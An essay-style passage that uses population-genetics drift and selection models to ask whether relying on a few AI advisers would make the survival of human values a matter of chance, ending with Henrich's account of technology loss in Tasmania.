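# Whether concentrating AI decision-making leaves the survival of human values to chance rather than selection

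## The question and the argument behind it

Cultural evolution is the study of how and why the habits, norms, skills and beliefs that people learn from one another spread or die out. Its researchers took much of their mathematics from population genetics, including the result, known to geneticists for about a century, that chance matters more in a small population than in a large one. The question is what that result implies for human values if a few AI systems and their owners come to set the values of most institutions, making the relevant population very small. Which values would survive, and would anything about those values explain why they did?

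A thousand hypothetical towns must each decide what to do with a first-time thief. Some jail the thief, some make the thief repay the victim, some hold a public shaming, and two hundred forgive a first offence. Nobody coordinates this. Each town has its own elders, clergy and precedents, and a town that changes its practice has usually observed a neighbour first. Then the councils start consulting AI advisers, of which there are only three. The advice is cheap and well informed, and after a generation few councils consult anyone else, so nearly all the towns now give one of at most three answers.

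If we assume, very crudely, that each of the three advisers picked up its answer from one town drawn at random, the chance that none of them drew a forgiving town is $0.8^3$, or about 51 per cent. With a thousand independent draws, that chance falls to $0.8^{1000}$, or roughly one in $10^{97}$. Neither calculation depends on whether forgiveness is a good way to treat thieves.

Developers do not choose a model's values at random. But people do take moral advice from language models, and *Growth First, Care Second* (2026), a paper on the values that models favour in everyday dilemmas, cites evidence that people find this advice trustworthy, perhaps more so than advice from ethicists.

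### What "concentrated" covers

Concentrated AI decision-making can mean that only a few companies are able to train the most capable models. It can also mean that many institutions rely on the same few models. For example, a hundred software firms might sell advice systems to the thousand towns, and all hundred systems might run on the same model. Or it can mean that only a few people write the guidelines that developers train models to follow on what to recommend and what to refuse.

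Having few developers and having few moral outlooks tend to go together, but either can occur without the other. One developer could in principle sell a thousand models with a thousand moral outlooks, while ten rival developers could end up with a single outlook because they train on much the same text and hire much the same staff. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models affect people's value priorities, describes existing products in roughly the second way: they differ in architecture and style, but their developers work in overlapping linguistic and cultural environments and use overlapping methods of alignment (making a model behave as intended).

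The argument applies whether the AI system makes the decision itself or only advises, as long as others take their values from it. In the study of cultural evolution, a role model is any person, institution or AI system that others copy, and one-to-many transmission is copying in which only a few role models pass their variants to everyone else.

### Values as things people copy

A cultural variant is one of several alternative forms of a socially learned trait. For example, jailing, repayment, shaming and forgiveness are variants of a norm about theft. A value is a standard that people or institutions use to judge what is good or what to do, and the argument treats it as a socially learned trait like any other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) also counts values, along with skills and artefacts, as cultural traits, meaning traits whose development depends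 on social learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes attitudes and norms in its definition of culture.

The historian Joseph Fracchia and the biologist Richard Lewontin reject evolutionary accounts of culture. They deny that culture contains anything like biological reproduction or natural selection, and they object that such accounts leave out relations of social power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) reviews their objections. Most researchers in the field respond by narrowing their aim to tracking how common each cultural variant is and explaining changes in those frequencies by how individuals learn.

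A different worry is that values are too vague to count, and that people blend them and misremember them. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, answer it with a model due to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Each learner averages the behaviour of two cultural parents and makes some error in doing so. If $V$ is the variance in behaviour and $\varepsilon$ the variance of the errors, then after one round of learning

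$$V' = \tfrac{1}{2}(V + \varepsilon).$$

Averaging halves the existing variation while error adds new variation, and the two balance at $V = \varepsilon$. So variation persists without any gene-like unit of culture, and selection can act on it. If people copied perfectly, $\varepsilon$ would be zero and averaging would eliminate the variation.

Selection happens when some variants become more common than others because their own properties make them more likely to survive or be copied. If repayment leads to fewer repeat thefts, and neighbouring councils notice and adopt it, that is selection. Selection can be fast. In McElreath and Henrich's example, nearly all Iowa farmers took up hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941. It yielded 20 per cent more than the older varieties. In a simple model where each farmer compares results with a random other farmer once a year and tends to copy the better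 performer, a 20 per cent advantage spreads much too slowly to match the record. The model needs an advantage of about 50 per cent, so whatever the farmers were doing magnified the effect of the difference in yield. A norm that spreads by selection is not necessarily a good one. It can spread because it is easy to remember, or because it flatters the people who hold it.

Drift is change caused by chance differences in which variants get copied, regardless of their properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large handful will get colours in about the same proportions as the urn, but a small handful may look quite different, and after repeated small draws some colours will be gone. Someone who peeks and picks out the red balls is selecting. The philosopher John Beatty described drift as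 indiscriminate sampling and selection as discriminate sampling. Roberta Millstein added that both terms should refer to the process and never the outcome, since either process can lead to the same outcome, such as an urn full of red balls.

Millstein's point bears on what "arbitrary" means. If all thousand towns end up practising repayment, that alone doesn't show whether drift or selection caused it. A value that survived by drift may also be an excellent one. Calling its survival arbitrary means only that it didn't survive because it was excellent. A variant that has replaced all the others, whether by drift or selection, has reached fixation.

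Value diversity is how many distinct values people hold and how evenly they hold them, and it can be measured within groups or between them. Suppose 500 towns unanimously favour jail and 500 unanimously favour repayment. All the disagreement then lies between towns. If each of the thousand towns were evenly split instead, the overall tally would be the same, but all the disagreement would lie within towns. Geneticists measure this difference with a ratio called $F_{ST}$, the share of total variance that lies between groups, which *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* applies to culture. $F_{ST}$ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. For actual countries, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports estimates from the World Values Survey of between 0.10 and 0.20, which is low in absolute terms but far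 above most genetic figures. $F_{ST}$ does not measure total diversity, and if every town adopted repayment, there would be no variance to divide.

Drift tends to reduce diversity within each isolated town but increase diversity between towns, because each town loses different variants. The nineteenth-century naturalist John Gulick noticed something like this in snails, which took different forms in places with very similar conditions. Towns lose their differences from one another only when they all copy from the same few sources.

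### Three senses of "drift"

The mathematics applies to drift in the geneticist's sense. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, applied this sense to first names, archaeological pottery and patent applications. In each case a few variants were very common and many were rare, in proportions that a simple model of random copying can reproduce, and they concluded that many cultural choices are "value-neutral". Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, recount that later researchers pointed out that other processes yield the same proportions, and that parents abandon a name faster if it became popular faster, which chance would not produce. Lewis Binford, the archaeologist who tried to define cultural drift properly in the 1960s, thought it could explain small differences between artefacts but doubted that it was strong enough to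 change norms.

The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" more broadly than geneticists use "drift". In *Our Big Oops*, the term covers change within a culture, much of it driven by activists, that selection between cultures no longer corrects. He explicitly includes random walks away from what once worked. He also includes "predictable drifts", which are not drift in the geneticist's sense. In these, people slide back towards inclinations that earlier cultural selection had trained out of them, such as laziness or a preference for the present.

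Writers on the long-term future often use "value drift" for any change in values, whatever the cause, so the abolition of slavery would count.

The three senses of drift don't always apply to the same cases. Suppose people come to prefer small families because they are cheaper and leave more free time, and others copy them. A geneticist would not call this drift, because the small family spreads on account of its own properties. Hanson would call it cultural drift if it left the culture shrinking and no rival culture was in a position to stop the trend. It is value drift on anyone's account. The thousand towns that lost forgiveness in an unlucky draw, by contrast, drifted in all three senses. Somebody who reads Hanson's evidence on falling fertility as evidence that chance rules cultural change has confused two of these senses. The mistake is an old one. Billiard and Alvergne report that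 early uses of "cultural drift" in anthropology already conflated directional change with the build-up of undirected variation. Mathematicians add to the confusion by using "drift" for the directional part of a random process. The argument below depends on the geneticist's sense throughout.

### The argument

The argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from several literatures, and none of the authors discussed here asserts all of them together.

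1. When many people and institutions copy their values from few independent sources, chance outweighs selection in settling which values survive, unless selection is strong.
2. Selection on values is too weak to compensate.
3. AI leaves few independent sources of values.
4. AI makes the outcome permanent.

Therefore the values that survive are arbitrary, and value diversity is lost for good.

5. This is worse than an outcome in which values survive by selection.

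Premises 1 to 3 show that the surviving values are arbitrary, and premise 4 extends a bad outcome in one generation to later ones. Arbitrariness and loss of diversity are separate conclusions. If the thousand towns all settled on repayment because it plainly works best, diversity would be gone, but chance would have had little to do with it. Premise 5 differs in kind from the first four, which are claims about what happens and which someone could accept without feeling alarm.

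Premise 1 has the longest history. In 1981 Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman applied models from genetics to culture. As Billiard and Alvergne summarise it, their work showed that if innovation is rare and selection weak, cultural change can be written as the sum of a selective part and a random part. The random part depends on how a population organises its learning, including whether many people learn from one. Small populations lose more traits by chance. Much of the premise's intuitive appeal comes from a related idea, Joseph Henrich's 2004 model of how Tasmania's small population might have lost technology. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, by Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), extends that model to AI. In their simulations, people who let AI do most of the work learn more accurately at first but vary less. People who use it only for suggestions overtake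 them after 18 generations, because wide variation occasionally produces someone better than the best existing practitioner. Even so, copying the successful favours heavy reliance on AI within a well-mixed population, and only competition between groups with strong boundaries can reverse that. But Zhong and colleagues study skills, which can be ranked as better or worse, and make no claim about which moral values would survive.

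Hanson, the obvious source for premise 2, holds that selection between whole cultures has become very weak, but he does not extend this to a world run by AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he expects selection among digital minds to increase greatly, as they multiply until their wages fall to subsistence. He thinks variety could fall, because cheap communication would push towards a single culture, or rise, because different groups might manage the transition from human workers differently. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he suggests that capitalism, left to run the world of AIs, might end cultural drift, unless people shield AIs from competition or bind them to human culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) departs from premise 2 in another way, arguing that AI systems that create, spread and choose cultural products exert their own selection pressure, favouring whatever AI systems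 find easy to understand and pass on or whatever benefits them. One example is "Sydney", the erratic persona of an early Microsoft chatbot. It entered general culture and the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could reproduce it in unrelated models.

Premise 3 has the most parallels in other papers. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a narrowing of language, perspective and reasoning, and *Growth First, Care Second* warns of value homogenisation, where models consistently amplify some values and suppress others. People's values can also shift in a common direction without people becoming more alike. Participants in *Deflecting the Value Compass* shifted temporarily towards personal concerns after talking with models, but the study detected no convergence among them.

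*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes nearest to joining premises 3 and 4. In its formal model, people and language models learn from each other in a loop, and too much trust in the models entrenches confident false beliefs across the population. In its simulations, diversity of knowledge and values falls before the population reaches that state. The paper also reports drops in conceptual diversity in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that coincided with new model versions, and it presents these as partial support. Premise 4 requires value lock-in, an event after which powerful actors can, with high probability, hold only values from a much smaller set. This is broader than entrenched false belief, because true beliefs and good values could also be locked in.

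Premise 5 is the least often stated, and an exchange about Hanson's work shows why it needs to be. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem, since healthy selection replaces failing cultures with better-adapted ones. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that its replacement would destroy, and that Romans who liked their cultures should have wanted to prevent the Christian takeover. His reply treats being outcompeted as a loss too, whereas under premise 5 it is better than losing to chance.

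## When chance outweighs selection in a small population

The model behind premise 1 goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it in 1922. That work brought the mathematics of chance changes in finite populations into evolutionary biology, according to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed the theory further in 1931, and the model is now named after both men.

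### The Wright-Fisher model

The Wright-Fisher model can describe the thousand towns before any of them consults an AI adviser, with towns in place of genes. At the end of each round, every town drops its policy on first-time thieves and copies the one that a randomly chosen town, possibly itself, had in that round. The towns choose independently, so one town may be copied four times and another not at all. No policy is more attractive than any other, and towns never miscopy a policy or invent a new one.

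Each town is in effect tossing a weighted coin, a comparison that Charlesworth (2009) also makes in a review of the genetic theory. If 200 of the thousand towns forgive, every town has a 20 per cent chance of copying forgiveness. With $N$ towns and a current share $p$, the chance that exactly $j$ towns forgive in the next round is

$$P(j) = \binom{N}{j}\, p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{N-j}.$$

The average share in this distribution is $p$, so on average the model pushes forgiveness neither up nor down. The variance of the share is $p(1-p)/N$, which shrinks as the population grows. With a thousand towns, 200 of which forgive, the typical change in one round is about 13 towns, so the number that forgive next time will probably be between 187 and 213. With five towns, one of which forgives, there is a 33 per cent chance that none will forgive next time and a 26 per cent chance that two or more will.

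Each round starts from the share the last one left, and nothing pulls it back towards 20 per cent, so the share eventually reaches zero or 100 per cent and stays there. Because the expected share remains 20 per cent throughout, forgiveness has exactly a 20 per cent chance of becoming every town's policy. More generally, a variant with no copying advantage reaches fixation with a probability equal to its starting share.

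That result holds for five towns and for a thousand. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) write in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* that population size affects the rate of drift but not its eventual outcome. From a starting share of 20 per cent, $N$ towns take about $N$ rounds on average to become uniform, which is five rounds for five towns and a thousand for a thousand towns. If a round is a human generation of 25 years, the thousand towns will need about 25,000 years, and many other things will happen to them in that time.

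So if no values had a copying advantage, chance would decide which ones survived with or without concentration. Concentration would only produce the result sooner. It can change which values win only if some have an advantage that would have helped them in a large population.

### How fast diversity disappears

A convenient measure of diversity is the chance $H$ that two towns picked at random have different policies. Consider any two towns in the new round. With probability $1/N$ they copied the same town, in which case they agree. Otherwise they copied two different towns, which disagreed with probability $H$. Therefore

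$$H' = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) H,$$

and after $t$ rounds the fraction $(1-1/N)^t$ of the original diversity is left, on average. When the population departs from the ideal rules, the effective population size $N_e$ takes the place of $N$. After ten rounds about 11 per cent is left at $N_e = 5$ and 99 per cent at $N_e = 1{,}000$.

These figures leave out innovation. Suppose that each time a town copies, it has a small probability $\mu$ of adopting a policy nobody has tried before. Loss and innovation then reach a balance, which depends on the product $2N_e\mu$. Premo and Tostevin (2016), in *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape*, use this product as their measure of diversity at equilibrium, following earlier work by the geneticists Motoo Kimura and James Crow. In terms of $H$ the balance is roughly

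$$H \approx \frac{2N_e\mu}{1 + 2N_e\mu}.$$

With one innovation per thousand acts of copying, two random towns disagree about 67 per cent of the time at $N_e = 1{,}000$ and about 1 per cent of the time at $N_e = 5$. To restore 67 per cent at $N_e = 5$, about one act of copying in five would have to produce something new. Even if people keep having new ideas, then, diversity can stay low, because in a very small effective population most new ideas vanish about as fast as they arrive.

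### Adding a copying advantage

If one policy has a selection coefficient $s$ of 0.05, a town choosing whom to copy is 1.05 times as likely to pick a given town with that policy as a given town without it. How often does the favoured policy win?

Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, found the general answer. Let $u(p)$ be the chance that a variant now at share $p$ eventually replaces all the others. After one more round the share will have moved a little, up or down. Only the present share matters for the future, so the chance of winning, averaged over all the places the share might move to, must equal $u(p)$ itself. If the moves are small, that requirement becomes

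$$M\,u'(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}V\,u''(p) = 0,$$

where $M = s\,p(1-p)$ is the average change per round and $V = p(1-p)/N_e$ is its variance. The factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, leaving $u'' = -2N_e s\,u'$. A variant at share zero can't win and a variant at share one has already won, and with those two conditions the solution is

$$u(p) = \frac{1 - e^{-2N_e s p}}{1 - e^{-2N_e s}}.$$

Kimura worked mainly with organisms that carry two copies of each gene, so his formula has a 4 where this one has a 2. But he noted that the derivation also holds for organisms with one copy. A town has one policy on theft, so the one-copy version applies here.

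If half the towns start with the favoured policy, it wins about 56 per cent of the time at $N_e = 5$ and 99.3 per cent at $N_e = 100$, even though its advantage is the same in both cases.

| $N_e$ | Diversity left after ten rounds, no innovation or selection | Chance that a variant with a 5 per cent advantage wins from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 54% |
| 5 | 11% | 56% |
| 20 | 60% | 73% |
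| 100 | 90% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.99% |

The formula depends on population size and advantage only through their product, $N_e s$. The usual rule of thumb is that chance dominates when $N_e s$ is well below 1 and selection dominates when it is well above 1. *Molecular Population Genetics* puts the boundary at exactly 1. Charlesworth describes a more gradual change, in which a favourable variant behaves almost as if it had no advantage when the product is 0.25 or less, and does about as well as it would in an infinitely large population when the product is above 1. With five role models and a 5 per cent advantage, the product is 0.25, so by Charlesworth's account the advantage would have almost no effect.

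The same rule shows which advantages concentration would cancel. In a population of a thousand, an advantage of 0.1 per cent is enough to bring $N_e s$ up to 1, but with five role models it takes 20 per cent. Concentration would therefore change the fate of values with advantages between those two figures. Values with smaller advantages were already subject to chance, and those with much larger ones would probably win anyway. A moral norm with an advantage per round as large as the 50 per cent that hybrid corn needed would win about nine times in ten from an even start, even with five role models. The argument therefore depends heavily on Premise 2, which has to show that most values have advantages below 20 per cent.

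The length of a round also matters, because $s$ is an advantage per round of copying. If councils revise their policies once a generation, they have 25 years to see that a norm cuts repeat thefts before they copy it. If they revise every few months, they won't have seen the results yet, and $s$ may be close to zero.

### How far to trust the formula

Kimura assumed a large population and small changes in each round. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (2023) uses his formula for populations of every size, but notes that it holds rigorously only when the population is large and selection is weak. A population of five does not meet the first condition. Charlesworth similarly warns that $N_e$ only approximates the rate of drift in very small populations and over short periods, and that breeders who work with small herds often need exact calculations.

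For two role models, the exact answer can be worked out by hand. Suppose one has the favoured policy and the other doesn't. The next pair will both have it with a probability proportional to $(1+s)^2$, both lack it with a probability proportional to 1, or be split again, in which case the process repeats. The favoured policy therefore takes over with probability $(1+s)^2/(1+(1+s)^2)$. At $s = 0.05$ that is 52.4 per cent, and Kimura's formula gives 52.5. At $s = 1$, where the favoured policy is twice as attractive as its rival, the exact figure is 80 per cent and the formula gives 88. So in this case the formula is excellent for weak advantages, even in so small a population, but it overstates the effect of strong ones. The 56 per cent figure for five role models is therefore reliable enough, but a claim that a very large advantage would save the best value in a very small population would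 be less reliable.

Assuming an even start also overstates the effect of selection, because new moral ideas usually begin with one person or one town. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (2026) considers a single carrier with a 10 per cent advantage in a population of a thousand. Kimura's formula gives the carrier's variant an 18.1 per cent chance of taking over, and the exact value is 17.6 per cent. Even with a substantial advantage in a large population, an idea that starts with one carrier dies out more than four times in five, mostly because its few early carriers happen to find no imitators.

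Concentration makes those odds much worse. If influence is uneven enough to bring $N_e$ down to 200 while the number of towns stays at a thousand, the new idea's chance falls to 3.9 per cent. If the towns learn from only five role models in each round, it falls to roughly 0.15 per cent, mainly because the town with the new idea is unlikely to be among the five. That is hardly better than the 0.1 per cent chance of an idea with no advantage.

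Chance can also outweigh selection in a large population if the advantage fluctuates. Kimura considered variants whose $s$ changes at random from one round to the next. Suppose the average advantage is a tenth of the variance in $s$, and the variant starts at 1 per cent of a very large population. It then has only about a 3 per cent chance of taking over, although on average it is better than its rivals. The advantage of a value plausibly fluctuates in this way, since a norm of forgiveness may spread in quiet years and lose ground after a crime wave. Anyone who thinks that eight billion independent minds would reliably select the better values has to assume that the same values stay better for long enough.

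### Effective population size in culture

$N$ is a head count, which can be very misleading. There are about eight billion people, yet estimates of the human genetic $N_e$ are around 10,000, possibly because of past bottlenecks. Deffner and colleagues set out to develop a cultural version of $N_e$, with learners in place of offspring.

Let $k_i$ be the number of learners who copy person $i$ in one round. In a population of constant size the average of $k_i$ is 1. Its variance, $\sigma^2$, measures how unevenly influence is spread. Person $i$ is the shared role model of $k_i(k_i-1)/2$ pairs of learners. Adding this up over everyone and dividing by the number of possible pairs, $N(N-1)/2$, gives the chance that two random learners copied the same person:

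$$\frac{\sum_i k_i(k_i-1)}{N(N-1)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}.$$

In an ideal Wright-Fisher population of size $N_e$ that chance is $1/N_e$. Setting the two equal gives

$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}.$$

When everyone is equally likely to be copied, $\sigma^2$ is just under 1 and $N_e$ equals $N$. The more unevenly people are copied, the smaller $N_e$ becomes.

In one-to-many transmission, Deffner and colleagues let only $R$ people, picked at random in each round, serve as role models for all $N$ learners. The variance in influence is then $(N-1)/R$, and so

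$$N_e = R.$$

The total number of towns no longer affects $N_e$. With a thousand towns and five role models, each role model has about 200 imitators, the variance is 199.8, and $N_e$ is 5. With a million towns, the variance is about 200,000 and $N_e$ is still 5. This is because two random learners share a role model with probability one in five, however many other learners there are. This step is mathematically sound, and it lets an argument about tiny populations apply to a planet of billions.

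If the role models are unequally popular, $N_e$ is lower still. If $q_i$ is the share of learners who follow role model $i$, two learners share a role model with probability $\sum q_i^2$, and for a large population $N_e$ is one divided by that sum. For five advisers with 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the towns, $N_e$ is about 2.4.

Past population sizes also matter. Deffner and colleagues compare a stable population of 500 with a population of 1,000 that fell to ten people for a single generation, ten generations ago. The effective population size $N_e$ over several generations is the harmonic mean of the sizes, which gives great weight to the smallest, so $N_e$ for the larger population is about 92. At an innovation rate of 0.1, theory predicts 41 variants in the larger population and 223 in the stable one.

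The example explains the concept well, but it would make a poor forecast. At that innovation rate, a thousand people produce about a hundred new variants every generation, so anyone who counted would find far more than 41. The prediction assumes the population has reached equilibrium at the smaller size. Deffner and colleagues acknowledge that culture might recover from a bottleneck much faster than genes do. How long the effects of a cultural bottleneck last depends on how freely people innovate afterwards and whether others copy the new variants.

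### Who is connected to whom

Deffner and colleagues also placed 1,000 simulated people in networks and let each copy only direct neighbours. When the links are random, the number of links does not affect $N_e$, because nobody is systematically more influential than anyone else.

In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many links and most people have few. The hubs' variants spread widely, influence becomes uneven, and both $N_e$ and diversity fall. In the extreme case, the network is a star, in which everybody learns from a handful of people at the centre.

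A small-world network consists of tight local clusters with a few long-distance links. Influence is more even in such a network than under random copying, because only a small circle can copy each person, so $N_e$ exceeds the head count $N$. A rare variant that would soon disappear in a well-mixed population can persist inside one cluster for a long time. Larger clusters, or more links between them, bring $N_e$ back down towards $N$, even though they give each person more people to learn from. In this model, giving every town access to every other town's experience therefore removes some of the protection for variety.

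The same population can have a different $N_e$ for each trait. In Premo and Tostevin's simulations, 25 groups of foragers pass on two habits, neither of them useful. Other groups can observe one habit only at a group's main camp, and the other at temporary camps as well. The less visible habit stays more diverse. Similarly, if councils all take advice on punishing theft from the same five sources but still learn how to run festivals from their neighbours, $N_e$ falls for punishment but not for festivals. So we can't say whether "values" have a small effective size without specifying which values, and who learns them from whom.

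Deffner and colleagues knew of no method for estimating $N_e$ in a complex cultural system, and they think the theory needs considerable development before anyone can estimate it.

### When effective size and diversity come apart

Diversity rises and falls with $N_e$ in one-to-many transmission, but Deffner and colleagues found other cases where it doesn't. This complicates Premise 1.

One is migration. They simulated two separate populations and let a few people move between them in each round, taking their variants along. Even a little movement made each population clearly more diverse than an isolated one, and further movement added hardly anything. Yet $N_e$ stayed where it was, because migrants are no more and no less likely than anyone else to become role models. What kept diversity up was a second population that had drifted somewhere else. (Geneticists who measure $N_e$ for a whole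 set of populations together get a different answer. Charlesworth notes that limited migration greatly increases it.)

A world with few sources of values might therefore keep considerable variety if even a small community continued to learn separately and occasionally passed on its ideas. Those ideas would have to reach the role models, though. If the thousand towns take their policies only from five advisers, a migrant with an unusual policy has no effect until one of the advisers adopts it.

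Anti-conformity, the habit of copying rare variants more often than their share would predict, lowers $N_e$ because carriers of rare variants attract more than their share of imitators, which makes influence uneven. It also raises diversity, because the extra copying favours the variants closest to disappearing.

Conformity produces the opposite mismatch. When simulated learners strongly prefer common variants, $N_e$ drops at first and then recovers almost to the full head count, because once nearly everyone has the same variant, it no longer matters whom anyone copies. The diversity has gone by then, so measuring only $N_e$ would miss the loss. Weaker conformity or anti-conformity leaves $N_e$ largely unchanged.

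### Role models that stay

The one-to-many model draws new role models at random from the whole population each round. Churches, courts and AI companies don't work that way, and the difference completely changes the numbers.

Suppose the thousand towns have five permanent advisers whose policies never change. Chance acts only once, when the advisers first acquire their policies. On average, that draw preserves 80 per cent of the original diversity, and later rounds remove no more. The figure of 11 per cent applies only if five new towns become advisers in every round. Permanence also stops selection. A policy with a 5 per cent advantage gains slightly more followers at the start, but this gain never compounds, because the advisers learn nothing from the towns.

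Most real cases lie in between. For example, one adviser, picked at random, might leave the market from time to time, and its successor might copy the policy of a random town. The towns got their policies from the existing advisers, so the successor in effect copies one of them. After five such replacements, about 66 per cent of the diversity among the advisers remains on average, compared with 80 per cent after a single fresh draw of all five. Persistent institutions can therefore slow drift in calendar time without preventing it. The rate of drift depends on how often the role models renew their values and whether they take them from people they have already taught or from somebody else.

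### Looking for drift in names and verbs

None of this shows that drift has ever determined an outcome that people care about. Researchers who want to detect drift usually use the neutral model, in which no variant has an advantage, as their null hypothesis. They calculate what random copying would produce and look for departures from it.

Bentley and colleagues (2007) measured turnover, the number of new entries on a list of the most popular variants each period. Random copying predicts steady turnover, whose rate depends on the length of the list and the amount of innovation. They found steady turnover in pop music, first names and dog breeds in the twentieth-century United States. But the predicted rate doesn't depend on population size, so we can't tell from a good fit whether people are copying from five role models or five million.

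Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that random copying explained how popularity was distributed among dog breeds in each of fifty years, apart from large changes in a few breeds. They considered this neutral model useful because researchers can use such exceptions to see where to look for a cause.

*You Name It* reports that the popularity of Norwegian surnames fluctuates much as drift would predict, while first names follow far more regular paths. This neutral model of drift fails where people exercise taste, as parents do when they choose a first name but mostly don't when they pass on a surname.

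Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, point out that neutral copying can't explain why some traits come and go in cycles while others become entrenched. They estimated how a name's growth depends on how common it already is. According to *Choosing a baby name is not as random as we think*, a news report on the research, a name given to one American baby in 10,000 tends to grow by 1.4 per cent a year, while a name given to more than one in 100 shrinks by 1.6 per cent. Dog breeds show a similar pattern. This isn't drift, since rarity itself makes a name more attractive. But the advantage doesn't reflect the merits of the particular name, because any other name would do equally well at the same level of popularity. A value could also spread because of how common it is rather than its merits, and its success would be just as arbitrary as if it had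 spread by chance. The bias in names protects variety, but a preference for common moral views over rare ones would destroy it.

*Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) is the most ambitious test. It used large collections of historical English to test whether grammatical changes came from selection or drift. One of the researchers told Penn Today that before debating which psychological or social forces changed a language, "we must first ask whether there was any force at all".

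Their method, the Frequency Increment Test, comes from population genetics. It takes a variant's share of use at a series of dates, such as "dove" as against "dived", and divides each change by the size of change that drift would typically produce at that share over that interval. Under drift, the rescaled changes should average about zero, so a consistent trend in one direction counts as selection. A few verbs showed such a trend, and "dove" became more common around the time that cars made people say "drove" more often. Most verbs showed no evidence of selection, and chance had more effect on rare words than on common ones. This difference between rare and common words is the sampling effect of the Wright-Fisher model within a single language, because a speaker who seldom hears a verb learns its past tense from only a few examples.

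Finding no evidence of selection is a weaker result than finding drift, because a short or noisy record can hide a real advantage. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues, in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis and agreed that chance plays a part overall, but found that the result for an individual verb can change with how the researcher divides the centuries into periods. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, instead trained a neural network to distinguish simulated histories with selection from those without. They report that it overcomes some of the test's problems. But a classifier trained on only two kinds of history will assign every real one to one or the other, including histories shaped by novelty-seeking, conformity or government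 decree.

A subtler problem with applying these methods to values is that a study of many variants will probably include some that spread by luck. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* gives this warning about mutations in viruses. Historians of morality mostly study the norms that prevailed, and in a large enough collection of norms, the success of some would look impressive even if only chance were involved.

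Values are also harder to test than verbs. A record of grammar can span centuries of text, whereas a survey question about punishment, asked every few years since the 1980s, yields perhaps a dozen data points. Researchers have also mostly tested traits that have few consequences so far. Newberry and Plotkin describe names and decorative styles as often arbitrary to begin with. People argue about how to treat thieves, and they can see some of what happens when a town gets it wrong, so it would be rash to infer from baby names that moral norms drift.

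Comparing populations of different sizes would test premise 1 more directly. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* cites a finding that languages with more speakers change faster as evidence that selection overcomes drift more easily in large populations. The inference has some merit, because under pure drift the rate of replacement shouldn't depend on population size. A larger population produces more new variants, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. But large languages also tend to have more contact with outsiders and more adult learners, and either could speed up change. A language with few speakers also isn't much like a thousand towns with five advisers, since its speakers can all still learn from one another.

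## Henrich's model of lost technology in Tasmania

The best-known case of a small population losing part of its culture is the loss of tools in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. As the last ice age ended, the sea rose over the land bridge, and by about 10,000 years ago it had cut the Tasmanians off. The strait is now 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, perhaps 4,000 people lived on the island, with the simplest technology of any society known at the time.

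In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) tried to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. Their entire toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs, and people kept warm by draping wallaby skins over their shoulders and greasing their bare skin. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds more. Henrich lists what the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed": bone tools, cold-weather clothing, hafted tools (those with a separate handle), nets, traps, fishhooks, fishing spears, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. He thinks the losses took about 8,000 years.

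### Lost, or never developed

Excavated remains support only a small part of that list. The best evidence is for bone tools, which people in Tasmania were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago there were none. The Europeans who later recorded the islanders' possessions never mentioned bone tools.

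Fish bones show a similar decline. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate. The bones then become rarer and disappear from sites all over the island by about 3,800 years ago. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suspects that the Rocky Cape fish came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich objects that seal bones continue in the later layers while fish bones don't. He adds that his explanation doesn't depend on fishing. If Bassett is right, fishing would move from the "lost" part of Henrich's list to the "never developed" part.

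No warm clothing survives, but wear marks on some of the old bone tools suggest that people made clothes with them, and they probably couldn't have got through an ice age there without any. The evidence for nets, hafted tools, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs comes from comparison with the mainland, because wood and fibre rarely last for thousands of years. The oldest boomerangs that archaeologists have found in Australia are only about 10,000 years old, so we can't tell from the remains whether the Tasmanians' ancestors had boomerangs before the sea rose.

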